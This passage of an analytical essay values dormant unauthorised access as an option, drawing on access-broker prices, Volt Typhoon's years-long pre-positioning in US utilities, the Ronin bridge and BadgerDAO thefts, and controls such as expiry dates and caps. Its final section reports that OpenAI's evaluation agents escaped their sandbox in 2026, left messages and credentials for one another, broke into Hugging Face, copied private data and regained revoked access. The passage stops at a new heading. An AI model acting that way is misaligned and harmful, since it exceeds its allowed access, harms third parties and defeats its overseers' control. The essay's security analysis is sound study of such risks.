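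All of these intruders were people. Mandiant found them using AI tools to write lures and search for credentials, but did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. An AI agent might keep its access for more or less time than a human intruder, depending on how closely its operator watches it and whether anyone revokes its keys.

### Passing access on

The people who break into a company are often not the ones who extort it. Some groups specialise in getting in, through methods such as malicious advertisements and fake browser updates, and then sell the foothold or hand it to someone else. In 2025, 10% of the intrusions Kutscher reports began with such an earlier compromise. Among ransomware cases the share was 30%, up from 15% in 2024.

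The median time between the first break-in and the second group's gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No human could negotiate a sale that quickly. In many cases, as SecurityWeek explains, the first group's malware installs the second group's automatically, under terms the two have agreed on beforehand. The hand-off transfers the option without exercising it, and according to Mandiant, the second group can then use the foothold "on their own timeline". The fast hand-off therefore doesn't show that criminals use access at once, as the model predicts they will when stakes are constant and they have nothing to wait for.

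In one case, a group that spreads fake browser updates infected a machine, and about 70 minutes later a second group, which overlaps with the Russian-speaking gang known as Evil Corp, began working on it by hand. The second group then destroyed the victim's backups and encrypted its servers. Seventy minutes is still very quick, but it is about 190 times as long as the median hand-off of 22 seconds. Help Net Security, which recounts the case, reports that 9% of investigations in 2025 involved such a division of labour, up from 4% in 2022, so the median applies to only a small share of investigations.

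Access sold openly changes hands far more slowly. BI.ZONE, a Russian security firm that tracks offers of access to Russian companies, told Коммерсантъ (*Доступ к делу*, 2026) that a typical lot sells in 7 to 14 days. Buyers reserve the most sought-after lots within one to three days, while expensive or specialised ones can take a month or two, or longer, to sell.

These selling times are a rough check on how long idle access lasts, because a seller has to keep the foothold alive until someone buys it. If idle access had a median life of 14 days, an expensive lot would have a 23% chance of still working after 30 days and a 5% chance after 60, and few buyers would pay a premium for those odds. With a median life of 122 days, the chances would be 84% and 71%, which would make the trade much easier to understand. This evidence is weak because an old advertisement may well be for access that no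 longer works, and selling times in Russia may not match dwell times among Mandiant's clients. Still, it is consistent with the suspicion that idle access lasts longer than the 14-day median.

### What access sells for

Price estimates vary with who collected them and where. The most recent are in the *2027 Threat Forecast* from ZeroFox, a threat intelligence firm. The Record, a news site, gives figures from another firm, Darkweb IQ, that start at nearly the same price, so the two sets of figures may not be independent. The highest average is from Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), a study of five criminal forums. In the table, a domain administrator is an account that controls a company's whole Windows network.

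| Compiled by | Period | What was on offer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroFox | Early 2023 | Basic access | $1,427 on average |
| ZeroFox | Third quarter of 2026 | Basic access | Under $500 on average |
| ZeroFox | 2026 forecast data | Domain administrator | About $8,000 on average |
| Darkweb IQ, in The Record | 2023 to 2026 | Access to a victim | From about $1,400 to $439 on average |
| BI.ZONE, in Коммерсантъ | 2026 | Typical access to a Russian company | $500–600 (median) |
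| BI.ZONE, in Коммерсантъ | 2026 | Domain or administrator access | $2,000–5,000 and up |
| Rapid7 | Second half of 2024 | All listings, three forums | $2,726 on average |
| Rapid7 | Second half of 2025 | All listings, five forums | $113,275 on average |

The averages in the last row can mislead. In 2025, Rapid7 added two forums to its sample, DarkForums, which had by far the highest asking prices, and RAMP, where the average was about $6,400. The forums in both years' samples showed no common trend, since the average rose sixfold on one and halved on another. The 2024 average of about $2,700 was also unrepresentative, because 39% of the sales fell between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*.

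The other sources agree fairly well that ordinary access now costs around $500 and that access with control of a network costs several times more, as one would expect if buyers pay for what a foothold lets them reach. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ZeroFox's analysts also expect access to software vendors to sell at a premium, because one compromised vendor can lead to many customers. The size of the company also affects the price. According to ZeroFox, one seller offering administrator access to a company with more than $3 billion in annual revenue refused to consider less than $20,000.

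Public prices are becoming less representative of the market. Police seized the XSS forum in July 2025 and RAMP in January 2026, and brokers moved much of their business to private channels such as the encrypted messenger Tox. ZeroFox counted about 620 public listings in the first quarter of 2025 and 370 a year later. If the best access is sold privately to trusted customers, as ZeroFox (2026) thinks very likely, the remaining public listings understate what it sells for.

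### Whether a price is a lower bound on value

Someone who buys access expects it to bring in at least the price, after all other costs, and the seller prefers the money to keeping the access. The price is therefore a lower bound on what the foothold is worth to the buyer. For anyone else who could sell similar access, the price minus the cost and risk of selling is also a lower bound, because they can choose to sell. Someone with a working domain administrator account and a buyer willing to pay $8,000 has an asset worth at least close to $8,000, even if they would never attack the company themselves.

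An asking price is much weaker evidence. It shows what a seller hopes to get, and an advertisement that stays up for two months suggests that nobody has yet agreed to pay it. The $20,000 minimum might be the seller's honest estimate of what a better offer later would bring, or a bargaining position.

The bound can also be far below the value, mainly because of competition. A buyer who expects to make a fortune from one company's network will not pay a fortune for access if access to similar networks sells for $500. The fall in basic prices since 2023 seems to result from this competition. Darkweb IQ describes an oversupply of access, and Chainalysis, the blockchain analysis firm whose report The Record was covering, pointed to AI and to malware that harvests saved passwords in bulk. BI.ZONE says competition also restrains prices in Russia, although the typical price there has held at about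 $500. Under these conditions, a low price reflects the cost of getting another foothold and is weak evidence of what a buyer can do with one.

Total payments suggest that the difference is large. Chainalysis traced about $14m to access brokers in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's estimate of ransom payments that year as $820m, so brokers received less than 2 cents for each dollar of ransom. This ratio is rough and could be too high or too low. Chainalysis cautioned, as quoted by BeInCrypto, that brokers also sell to one another and to criminals with other aims, and that many ransomware attacks involve no broker. It also expects to identify more of the brokers' accounts, which would raise the $14m.

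Part of the difference compensates the buyer for risk. In 2025 about 29% of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was nearly $60,000. If that payment is typical, an attack that reaches a ransom demand brings in about $17,000 on average. A buyer paying $500 per foothold would break even, before other expenses, if 3% of purchases got that far. We can't tell from the price alone whether most purchases fail or buyers keep nearly all of the profit.

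Many purchases can be expected to fail, because the access may have stopped working or may never have existed. BI.ZONE finds that middlemen often relist the same material under new descriptions, and that buyers pay more for access that is recent and verified. A seller who hands over a password also still knows it, so the buyer may be sharing the access with several other people, any of whom could use it first and alert the system's owner. An intruder who has exclusive access and knows it works faces neither problem, so the same foothold can be worth much more to its original holder than a stranger would pay.

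Market prices are least useful for valuing access to something that isn't worth anything yet. BI.ZONE told CNews' *Предложение корпоративных доступов на теневом рынке выросло на 20%* (2026) that a foothold sells for more the sooner a buyer can turn it into a completed attack. Chainalysis found that jumps in brokers' income tend to come about 30 days before jumps in ransom payments, which suggests that many buyers use the access they buy within weeks. Such buyers would pay almost nothing for a credential to an empty account, although the one in the original example was worth $76,000 to a holder who could wait.

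## Volt Typhoon: access held for years

Criminals who buy access mostly want to use it within weeks, but Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government attributes to the Chinese state, kept its access to some American networks for at least five years. As of October 2026, neither the American agencies nor the security firms that track the group have reported that it used this access to damage or shut down anything. China denies hacking American infrastructure.

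The main public record of Volt Typhoon is the advisory *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it on 7 February 2024 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The group had broken into organisations that run communications, energy, transport and water systems in the continental United States and in territories such as Guam. Some of these organisations were small but provided critical services to larger organisations or important locations.

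### How the access lasted

Volt Typhoon usually enters through a flaw in an internet-facing router, firewall or VPN device, and then looks for an administrator's password. It uses that password to reach the domain controller, the server that checks passwords on a Windows network, and copies the password database. The passwords in the database are scrambled, but the group can try to crack them on its own machines, where the victim can't detect the attempts. It then logs in as an employee and uses tools already on the network, which leaves little malware to find. In some cases the intruders may also have kept to the victim's office hours.

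After that they do very little except study the network and renew their passwords. This inactivity is one reason the agencies concluded, "with high confidence", that the group was pre-positioning itself for a later disruptive attack. The agencies also thought that the group's choice of targets made little sense for ordinary espionage. Most of the information it collected would help someone attack operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers.

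The advisory is somewhat inconsistent about how much the group took. It endorses industry reports that the intruders steal credentials, then go silent and copy no other data, but it also describes a victim from which they probably copied diagrams of control systems, relays and switchgear.

### Littleton, Massachusetts

On the Friday before Thanksgiving in 2023, the FBI called Nick Lawler, who runs the electricity and water utility in Littleton, a town of about 10,000 people. According to the American Public Power Association, the caller said the utility was one of about 200 victims, and Lawler suspected a scam until federal agents arrived the following Monday. The utility owned no power stations and was not part of the bulk electric system. A contractor had failed to patch the utility's firewall, and anyone with an administrator's credentials could reach the whole network.

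SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the intruders had been inside since February 2023, for "more than 300 days". The figure comes from Dragos, an industrial security firm that worked for the utility. It probably includes some time after the discovery, because the earliest possible start, 1 February, was only 289 days before the FBI's call. Investigators left the intruders in place for about another month to watch them. The intruders therefore went undetected for about 260 to 290 days, still more than twice the median dwell time for espionage groups.

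The intruders' credentials still worked during that extra month, but the access was probably worth much less than they believed, because the investigators could have cut it off if the intruders had tried anything. The holder of a foothold can't easily tell whether someone is watching it.

The intruders collected operating procedures and data on the grid's layout. Dragos, in a case study that promotes its own product, says they got no sensitive customer information. They never gained operational control of the water system, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. The utility rebuilt its network from scratch, so what they had learned about the old one became mostly useless. But their data on the physical grid may stay useful for years, so part of the value of access can remain after the access is lost.

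### What the group took and what it could do

A static tally for Volt Typhoon would consist mostly of passwords and technical documents. The table pairs some items from the CISA advisory and Dragos's findings with their possible use in a conflict.

| What the intruders copied or reached | What it could allow |
|---|---|
| Password databases for whole Windows networks | Logging in as anyone whose password the group cracks, including administrators |
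| Diagrams of control systems, relays and switchgear | Choosing which equipment to disrupt, and how |
| A water utility's server with saved remote-login sessions | Possible entry to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation |
| One victim's control system, with a second within reach | Interfering with the equipment those systems run |
| Littleton's operating procedures and grid layout | Knowing where an attack would do most harm |

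The entries in the right-hand column become more serious if the group acts against many victims on the same day. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2025), in *Setting the Stage*, argue that such attacks could delay or prevent the mobilisation of American forces in a conflict over Taiwan. Martin, in *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, asks readers to imagine dozens or hundreds of major ransomware attacks at once, with no ransom that victims could pay to end them. Both scenarios are hypothetical. The Littleton case shows that a foothold in a utility's office network may not give access to its pumps, and no public count exists of how many of the 200 victims' control systems the group could have reached.

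### After the exposure

The advisory described what every potential victim should look for, and in December 2023 the FBI had disrupted the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers that hid the group's traffic. Both should have raised the loss rate, but Volt Typhoon had already started on a replacement for the botnet. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes how the group passes its traffic through short-lived chains of hacked devices, a system that researchers at the telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. In the early chains, the operators used a device for one session and then restored it to its original state. They can build a new chain in under two minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), and Lumen has notified hundreds of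 victims.

Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told reporters in early 2026 that Volt Typhoon had continued to embed itself in American utilities during 2025 and had got "inside the control loop" that manages their industrial processes. SoylentNews, which carried his remarks, adds that Dragos had identified a separate group that breaks in first and then hands the access to Volt Typhoon, much as criminal access brokers do. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Volt Typhoon's activity has also affected Energy Department facilities.

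Officials have not changtheir view of what such access is for. In October 2026 Chris Butera of CISA said that actors affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing". His statement, reported in ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*, concerned an advisory on Integrity Tech, a Chinese company that the agencies link to hacking groups other than Volt Typhoon, so it is evidence of the official view of Chinese operations in general.

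### The parts of the option

If the official view is right, the uncertain event is a crisis or war between China and the United States, most likely over Taiwan. Idle access is most valuable when, as here, the stakes are close to zero in most years and enormous in a very few.

The strike price includes the footholds that an attack would expose, and probably others that rely on the same methods. It also includes any US retaliation, which in peacetime could mean a war that China doesn't want. But if the two countries were already at war, Lonergan and Poznansky see little that would stop China from using every available foothold against military targets (*A Tale of Two Typhoons*, 2025). The strike price is therefore lowest during a war, when the stakes are highest, which is another reason to wait. Lonergan and Poznansky are less sure about attacks on civilians, which might rally the American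 public behind a strong response.

A holder that leaves its access unused avoids nearly all of this. Martin points out that there is not yet any activity to retaliate for, and Ferren, in *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, writes that indictments and sanctions against front companies impose no meaningful penalty.

The risk of losing a foothold while waiting is hard to estimate from "at least five years", because that figure describes only the footholds that survived. Suppose the group started with 200 footholds, each with an independent 50% chance of surviving any given year. After five years about six would remain, and the chance that none did would be only 0.2%. A few very old footholds are therefore compatible with quite low Persistence. In reality the losses are linked, since one advisory can lead every victim to look for the same signs.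 They may also come at the worst time for the holder, if utilities search their networks or disconnect equipment as a crisis builds.

The remaining part is upkeep, which the earlier examples left out. Passwords change, so the group steals them again. In one network it probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years, and in another it did so twice in nine months. Let q be the probability each year of a crisis in which the holder would act, g the gain from acting after all costs, and m the yearly cost of upkeep. Acting ends the access. With w as the discount factor and P as Persistence, the value at the start of a year is

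V = qg − m + (1 − q)wPV,

which gives

V = (qg − m) / [1 − (1 − q)wP].

Suppose that q is 5%, g is 100 and w is 0.9. If the holder spends nothing and P is 0.3, the access is worth 6.7. If spending 1 a year on upkeep raises P to 0.9, the access is worth 17.4, and the holder would gain from that upkeep at any price below about 3.45 a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why a group might keep working for years on access that it never uses.

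What the holder spends on upkeep also gives a rough lower bound on how much it values the access, just as the price a buyer pays does for a purchase. That bound may be low. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes an advisory by CISA and its partners that described hidden networks of hijacked devices as a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable" way to connect. But Lumen linked the group to at least four confirmed zero-day flaws, which it could have saved for other uses. Much of that cost probably went toward gaining new footholds, so not all of it counts as upkeep of old ones.

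The formula takes q as given, but China would partly decide whether a crisis happened. Ferren warns that if Beijing believed its access could paralyse the American military, it might conclude that it could take Taiwan before the United States responded. The access would then raise q. A holder that can choose the date of the crisis can also pick a time when its footholds are in good order, so the access is worth more than the formula implies.

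### Rival readings

China's intent is inferred from the group's behaviour. Martin wrote in 2025 that the American government said there was no sign that China intended to activate its access. Five years without an attack are also weak evidence of intent. With q at 5%, there is a 77% chance that no crisis comes in five years, so a holder prepared to attack in a crisis would usually look the same as one that would never attack.

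Lonergan and Poznansky see Volt Typhoon's access as a capability held in reserve. They contrast it with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that spied on Americans through their telephone companies and benefited from its access immediately. Tim Haugh, a former head of the National Security Agency, told CBS News that access to a utility like Littleton's had no economic or intelligence value and would be useful only in a crisis. On this reading, the formula above applies without changes.

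Cyber persistence theory, by contrast, would count Volt Typhoon's access itself as a gain that China has already made. In their 2022 book of that name, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett argue that states compete online by continually exploiting one another's weaknesses. A state achieves a "fait accompli" when it makes a limited gain at a rival's expense and keeps it because the rival doesn't know, or can't or won't respond. Peterson, in *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure*, calls Volt Typhoon a great example, since the United States was unaware of the intrusions at first and then did little to suggest that China had crossed a line.

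To value this, let d be the benefit the position brings its holder each year, whether or not a crisis comes. V becomes (qg + d − m) / [1 − (1 − q)wP], and setting d to 1 raises V in the example from 17.4 to 21.7. If the position is worth having only because China might use it later, qg already includes that value, and adding it to d would count it twice. The benefit d should include only the position's present effects, such as making American leaders more cautious. A 2025 article by the theory's originators is closer to the reserve reading. It classes Volt Typhoon as "contingency campaigning", which it defines as peacetime activity that prepares for a future crisis and is not for gain now.

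Senator Mike Rounds sees the access as a deterrent. He told CBS News that China wants to be able to warn the United States that it can cause serious trouble. A warning works only if the other side knows about the access, so discovery would bring part of the benefit. The deterrent could even survive the loss of every known foothold if Americans believed China could get back in. This explanation fits poorly with the group's deletion of logs and the Chinese government's denials, although China could have begun in secret and later found the publicity useful.

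Some evidence also points to ordinary intelligence work. The Vanguard USA reports that most Silent Train targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, which are much more obvious targets for spies than a small-town water utility. The group used the network to copy data as well as to keep its access. If intelligence is the main purpose, most of the value lies in d, g may be small, and counting only the stolen data comes much closer to measuring the full value of the access. But the same foothold can serve both intelligence and disruption, and Lumen thinks the concentration of targets in Hawaii, California and Texas reflects preparation to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific.

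Disruptive code on control systems, or rehearsals of commands that shut equipment down, would support the view that the access is being held in reserve. Lee's claims are the closest to such evidence, since he also said that what the group took in 2025 was useful only for disruption or destruction, but his company sells protection against such attacks. Large quantities of stolen e-mail or weapons designs would suggest espionage, and deliberate hints from Chinese diplomats would suggest deterrence. Showing that the access already benefits China would require evidence that the United States had given something up because of it.

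Even a crisis might not reveal why a state holds access. In 2018 the American government accused Russia of penetrating energy, nuclear, water and aviation networks. Many people feared that Russia would use that access when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Lonergan and Poznansky found no sign by early 2025 that it had done so against the United States. Russia may have lost the access by then, wanted it only for intelligence, or judged that even this war did not justify using it.

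## The Ronin bridge: a temporary permission left in place

Volt Typhoon broke into networks and then worked for years to keep its access. The thieves who emptied the Ronin bridge in March 2022 also had to break in, but they relied on a permission that its owner had granted for a good reason and never revoked. According to Al-Monitor (2025), the Ronin theft was the largest in cryptocurrency history until a $1.5 billion theft in February 2025.

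### What the bridge held

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis runs for its online game Axie Infinity. To use Ethereum's currency, ether, on Ronin, players sent it to a bridge, a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The bridge kept the ether, and Ronin issued a token that the player could later exchange for it. The bridge therefore held everything users had deposited and not yet withdrawn, in ether and in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar.

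A program on Ethereum can't access Ronin's data, so the bridge released funds only when at least five of Ronin's nine validators, the computers that confirm its transactions, had signed the withdrawal. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), in which Sky Mavis disclosed the theft, says the company chose five because some validators had trouble keeping up with the chain. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, and another belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game.

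In November 2021 the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO to help it distribute free transactions. The DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist, which let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission.

According to Sky Mavis's post-mortem, Ronin's *Back to Building*, attackers used targeted fake messages to compromise one employee, and from there reached the company's four validators. They then got the DAO's signature through the server that handled free transactions. On 23 March 2022 they forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows, and discovered the theft on 29 March, after a user reported that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

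In a statement quoted by UPI (2022), the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group and APT38, which it links to North Korea. The U.S. Treasury also blamed Lazarus and put the loss at "almost $620 million".

Estimates of the loss differ mainly because the price of ether was rising. *SoK* (2025), a review of bridge thefts, values the stolen ether at $526m on the day of the theft, for a total of about $552m including the USDC. When the theft was discovered six days later, the same ether was worth $590m, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). If the attackers had waited those six days and found the same balance, they would have gained another $64m, but they could not have known the price would rise.

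### A ledger of the permission

| Date | Purpose | Known to have been taken through it | What it could reach with Sky Mavis's four validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Handling a surge in traffic | Nothing | All ether and USDC in the bridge |
| End of December 2021 | None | Nothing | All ether and USDC in the bridge |
| 22 March 2022 | None | Nothing | The same, worth about $550m |
| 23 March 2022, after the theft | None | 173,600 ether and 25.5m USDC | Any new deposits |
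| 29 March 2022 | None | 173,600 ether and 25.5m USDC | Nothing, since Sky Mavis paused the bridge and raised the threshold to eight |

The permission had not been needed for almost three months before the theft, but it still granted the same access. A static tally of the permission by itself would have been zero on every date before 23 March, as would a bond or charge based on what Sky Mavis had taken through it.

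Sky Mavis ran four validators and, from November, could obtain a fifth signature, so it could in principle have emptied the bridge without anyone else's agreement. An auditor could have seen this without a forecast, from a list of all the access Sky Mavis held and the rule for releasing funds. Estimating the rest of the option's value would have required forecasting how much the bridge would hold later and who might by then control Sky Mavis's systems.

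The permission's terms did not show how much ether users had deposited or what it was worth. Both could rise without anyone at the DAO changing a setting. The DAO also had a great deal of its own ether at risk. When the bridge reopened, Ronin reported that 56,000 of the stolen ether, almost a third, had come from the DAO's treasury.

In the main account in its alert, Sky Mavis wrote that the DAO had put the company on the allowlist. In the question-and-answer section, it wrote instead that the address of the DAO's validator was on the list. In both versions, the entry should have been removed in December.

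### What a fifth signature is worth

Let B be the balance of the bridge and n the number of other signatures that someone can produce. Ignoring costs, one more signature increases what that person can take by

B if n = 4, and 0 otherwise.

The extra signature makes a difference only to someone who already has exactly four others. With fewer, they still can't release anything, and with more, they don't need it. On 23 March, the DAO's signature was therefore worth $552m to someone who already controlled Sky Mavis's validators, but had no immediate value to someone who controlled no other validators. It could still have had option value for the second person, who might have obtained four more signatures later.

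The same reasoning applies to Sky Mavis's four keys, which could not release any money without a fifth signature. An auditor who values the keys and the permission separately gets zero for each. If the auditor instead measures how much the holder would lose without each one, both come to $552m, and their sum is twice what the bridge held. It makes more sense to put one value on all the access that a single holder or intruder could use together.

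A rough calculation shows how much a forgotten permission can add to the risk. Suppose that five separate organisations run the validators outside Sky Mavis, and that every organisation, including Sky Mavis, has an independent 5% chance each year of losing control of its keys to the same attacker. Without the permission, the attacker needs Sky Mavis's keys and at least one other. The chance of that is

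0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 1.1%.

With the permission in place, an attacker needs only Sky Mavis's keys, and the chance of theft in a year is 5%. On a balance of $552m, the permission raises the expected yearly loss from about $6m to $28m. The 5% is invented, but the permission makes theft several times more likely at any similarly low figure.

People have blamed different parts of this arrangement for the theft. Ronghui Gu, head of the security auditor CertiK, stressed the failure to revoke the permission (IT Pro, *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency*). Sky Mavis said the root cause was the small number of validators. *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (2025) attributes the theft to the low threshold and one company's control of four validators. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) similarly points to concentrated authority, as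 well as poorly protected signing systems.

These explanations are compatible, because the permission was valuable only in combination with the rest. If the bridge had required eight signatures, the attackers' five would not have released any funds. Removing the permission would have been the easiest fix, since by December nobody needed it. More validators or a higher threshold would have protected against other attacks too, but would have required more coordination for every withdrawal.

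### Token approvals and the BadgerDAO theft

On Ethereum, people routinely grant permissions over money they don't have yet. Many of the tokens people trade there follow a standard called ERC-20, under which an owner can approve somebody else, usually a program such as an exchange, to move tokens out of the owner's wallet. The approval sets a maximum amount, the allowance. If A is the unused allowance and B is the wallet's balance of that token, the approved party can take

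min(A, B).

Many apps ask for a practically unlimited allowance because each new approval costs the user a transaction fee. The amount at risk is then B, even as B changes. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, a 2022 study of these approvals, found that 60% of approval transactions were unlimited and that 2.9 million of 4.9 million users had made at least one. It classes an approval over an empty wallet as "low risk", but notes that the approved party can take any tokens that arrive later.

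One theft closely resembles the example of the empty account. According to BitDegree, a victim approved a scammer's access to a wallet that then stayed mostly empty for more than a year. On 2 July 2025 the victim deposited $762,397 and, ten minutes later, another $146,154. The scammer took all $908,551 a month later, 458 days after the approval. The case came to notice because the scammer eventually got money, so it is weak evidence of how often old approvals become valuable.

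The theft from users of BadgerDAO, which pays interest on bitcoin deposits, involved many approvals at once. Attackers obtained a key to BadgerDAO's account with Cloudflare, which it used to run its website. Bloomberg Law's *BadgerDAO Says Cloudflare Flaw Led to $130 Million Heist* (2021) reports that BadgerDAO blamed a flaw in how Cloudflare created accounts. The attackers used the key to add a script that asked visitors to approve the attackers' address.

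According to Microsoft's *Ice phishing on the blockchain* (2022), the script first appeared on 10 November 2021. The wallet maker Zengo dates the first approval to 20 November. Apart from one transfer on 21 November, which Microsoft thinks may have been a test, the attackers took nothing until 2 December. They then drained almost 200 accounts within ten hours. CoinDesk (2021) puts BadgerDAO's total loss at $130m. About $9m of that was recoverable, and the remainder matches Microsoft's figure of $121m.

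Zengo thinks the attackers were waiting for a big enough victim. On 1 December a user with about $50m granted them an approval, and Rekt's *Badger* says they took that money about six hours later. They then drained the other wallets. This fits the model of a holder who waits for high stakes, because a large theft from one wallet would alert BadgerDAO and put all the other approvals at risk. But the attackers never explained their timing, and a user had flagged a suspicious approval on BadgerDAO's chat server, which may have given them another reason to hurry.

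Each BadgerDAO approval worked on its own, unlike the fifth signature at Ronin. But the approvals were worth more together, because the attackers could use them all before anyone reacted. According to Rekt, more than 500 addresses had approved the attackers, and most of them lost nothing. Some of these addresses may have been empty, and BadgerDAO stopped further losses by pausing its contracts a few hours into the theft.

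The approvals were also public. Microsoft wrote a detector that looks for one address collecting approvals from several token contracts, and ran it on the records of the theft. It would have raised an alert on 20 November, 12 days before the main losses. Microsoft built the detector with this case in mind and doesn't say how many false alarms it would raise elsewhere. Still, the result shows that someone could have measured the access before anything was stolen.

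### Expiry dates and spending caps

An expiry date reduces Persistence to zero on a known day. If the Axie DAO's permission had expired at the end of December, the attackers would have had only four signatures in March and needed to compromise another validator. An expiry date would not have helped while the permission was still in use, and it gives an intruder who has everything else the attack requires a reason to act before the deadline.

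For BadgerDAO, the length of the permission would have mattered more. A 30-day limit would have changed nothing, since the attackers used every approval within about 12 days. A 24-hour limit would have ended the older approvals, but not the $50m approval. In the case BitDegree describes, a one-year limit would have ended the scammer's access about two months before the money arrived.

A spending cap limits how much an attacker can gain, not how long the access lasts. In the original example, the credential for an account with a 10% chance of holding $1m was worth $76,000. Capping total withdrawals at $500,000 reduces this to $36,000, and a cap of $100,000 reduces it to $4,000. At $50,000 or less, the credential is worth nothing, because the gain no longer exceeds the expected forfeiture. The cap therefore reduces the option's value by a larger proportion than it reduces the possible theft.

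The best cap on the Axie DAO's permission would have been zero for bridge withdrawals, since the job was to handle free transactions. Sky Mavis's accounts don't make clear whether the software could have made that distinction. Sky Mavis could also have capped withdrawals from the bridge itself, and it added several limits when it reopened the bridge in June 2022. Withdrawals of $10m or more now needed human review, and smaller ones shared a daily limit of $50m. With only the daily limit in place, attackers who went unnoticed for six days could still have taken about $300m, so a cap that resets needs somebody to watch the outflows. *Count of Monte Crypto* (2024) shows that such monitoring was feasible. Its accounting check examined more than 3 million Ronin bridge transactions and flagged both thefts.

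A faulty upgrade tested Ronin's caps in August 2024 by causing the bridge to misread the number of votes needed for a withdrawal. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that hackers withdrew about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, the maximum for each in a single transaction. Together these were about 1.4% of the more than $850m in the bridge. Ronin paused the bridge about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal, and the hackers returned the money for a $500,000 reward. They had reported the flaw themselves, so it isn't certain that the limit would have held a determined thief to the same amount.

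Caps on token approvals have a different weakness, because whoever writes the request chooses the amount. BadgerDAO's attackers could request an unlimited allowance, which users were used to granting. The attackers also switched to a less familiar type of request, which the MetaMask wallet displayed with weaker warnings. A cap would have protected these users only if the wallet or the token had enforced it by default, or if unlimited requests had been rare enough to look suspicious.

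## OpenAI's evaluation agents in 2026: access that outlived the run

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some of the agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The access they obtained outlasted the agents, much as the Axie DAO's permission had outlasted its purpose. The technical report OpenAI published the following month is detailed enough to reconstruct what access the agents held on each date, when they used it and when it was revoked.

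The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a flaw in a given program. Each attempt at a task is a run, and the agent stops when its run ends. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they all had access to the same internal store of software packages, Artifactory, and began leaving messages for one another there.

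### A ledger of the access

In the table, production workers are the computers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service.

| Date (2026) | Access held | Access used | Access removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Administrator access to the package store, with a persistent account | Until 4 July, to run commands in the store and share credentials | Nothing |
| 5 July | The same | No known use after the store failed late on 4 July | OpenAI found the account, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
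| 8 July | Internet access, regained by another route | To look for material about the evaluation | Nothing |
| 9 July | Access tokens valid for a year, and a substituted software image in the store | No known use of the image | Nothing |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, found online and shared with other runs | From 10 to 13 July, to get into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Code running on 41 Hugging Face production workers, and production credentials | To copy private data and four private code repositories | Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July |
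| 13 July | Administrator access to the rebuilt package store | To list its users and permissions | Nothing |
| 19 July | Key material left behind by earlier runs | By a different model in a separate run, to regain administrator access | OpenAI began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | 22 administrator accounts, and Hugging Face credentials stored outside OpenAI | Unknown | OpenAI removed the accounts. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials |

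Some of the counts are uncertain. OpenAI's narrative mentions one persistent account created on 26 June, while its list of events has two. OpenAI reports that 14 working credentials were found on 10 July, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report two in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

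The agents kept their first administrator access for nine days, compared with a median dwell time of 14 days for human intruders. But a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, after one day. The staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dwell time was one day or nine, depending on what counts as detection. Nine days is the relevant figure for valuing the access as an option, because an alert that leads to no action leaves the access as useful as before.

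Removing the agents' access did not keep them out for long either. OpenAI brought a rebuilt package store online on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again less than two days later. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. Rebuilding the store erased the old messages but not what the model had learned in training. A holder that can easily regain revoked access loses only the time and effort of getting back in.

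### Access passed between agents

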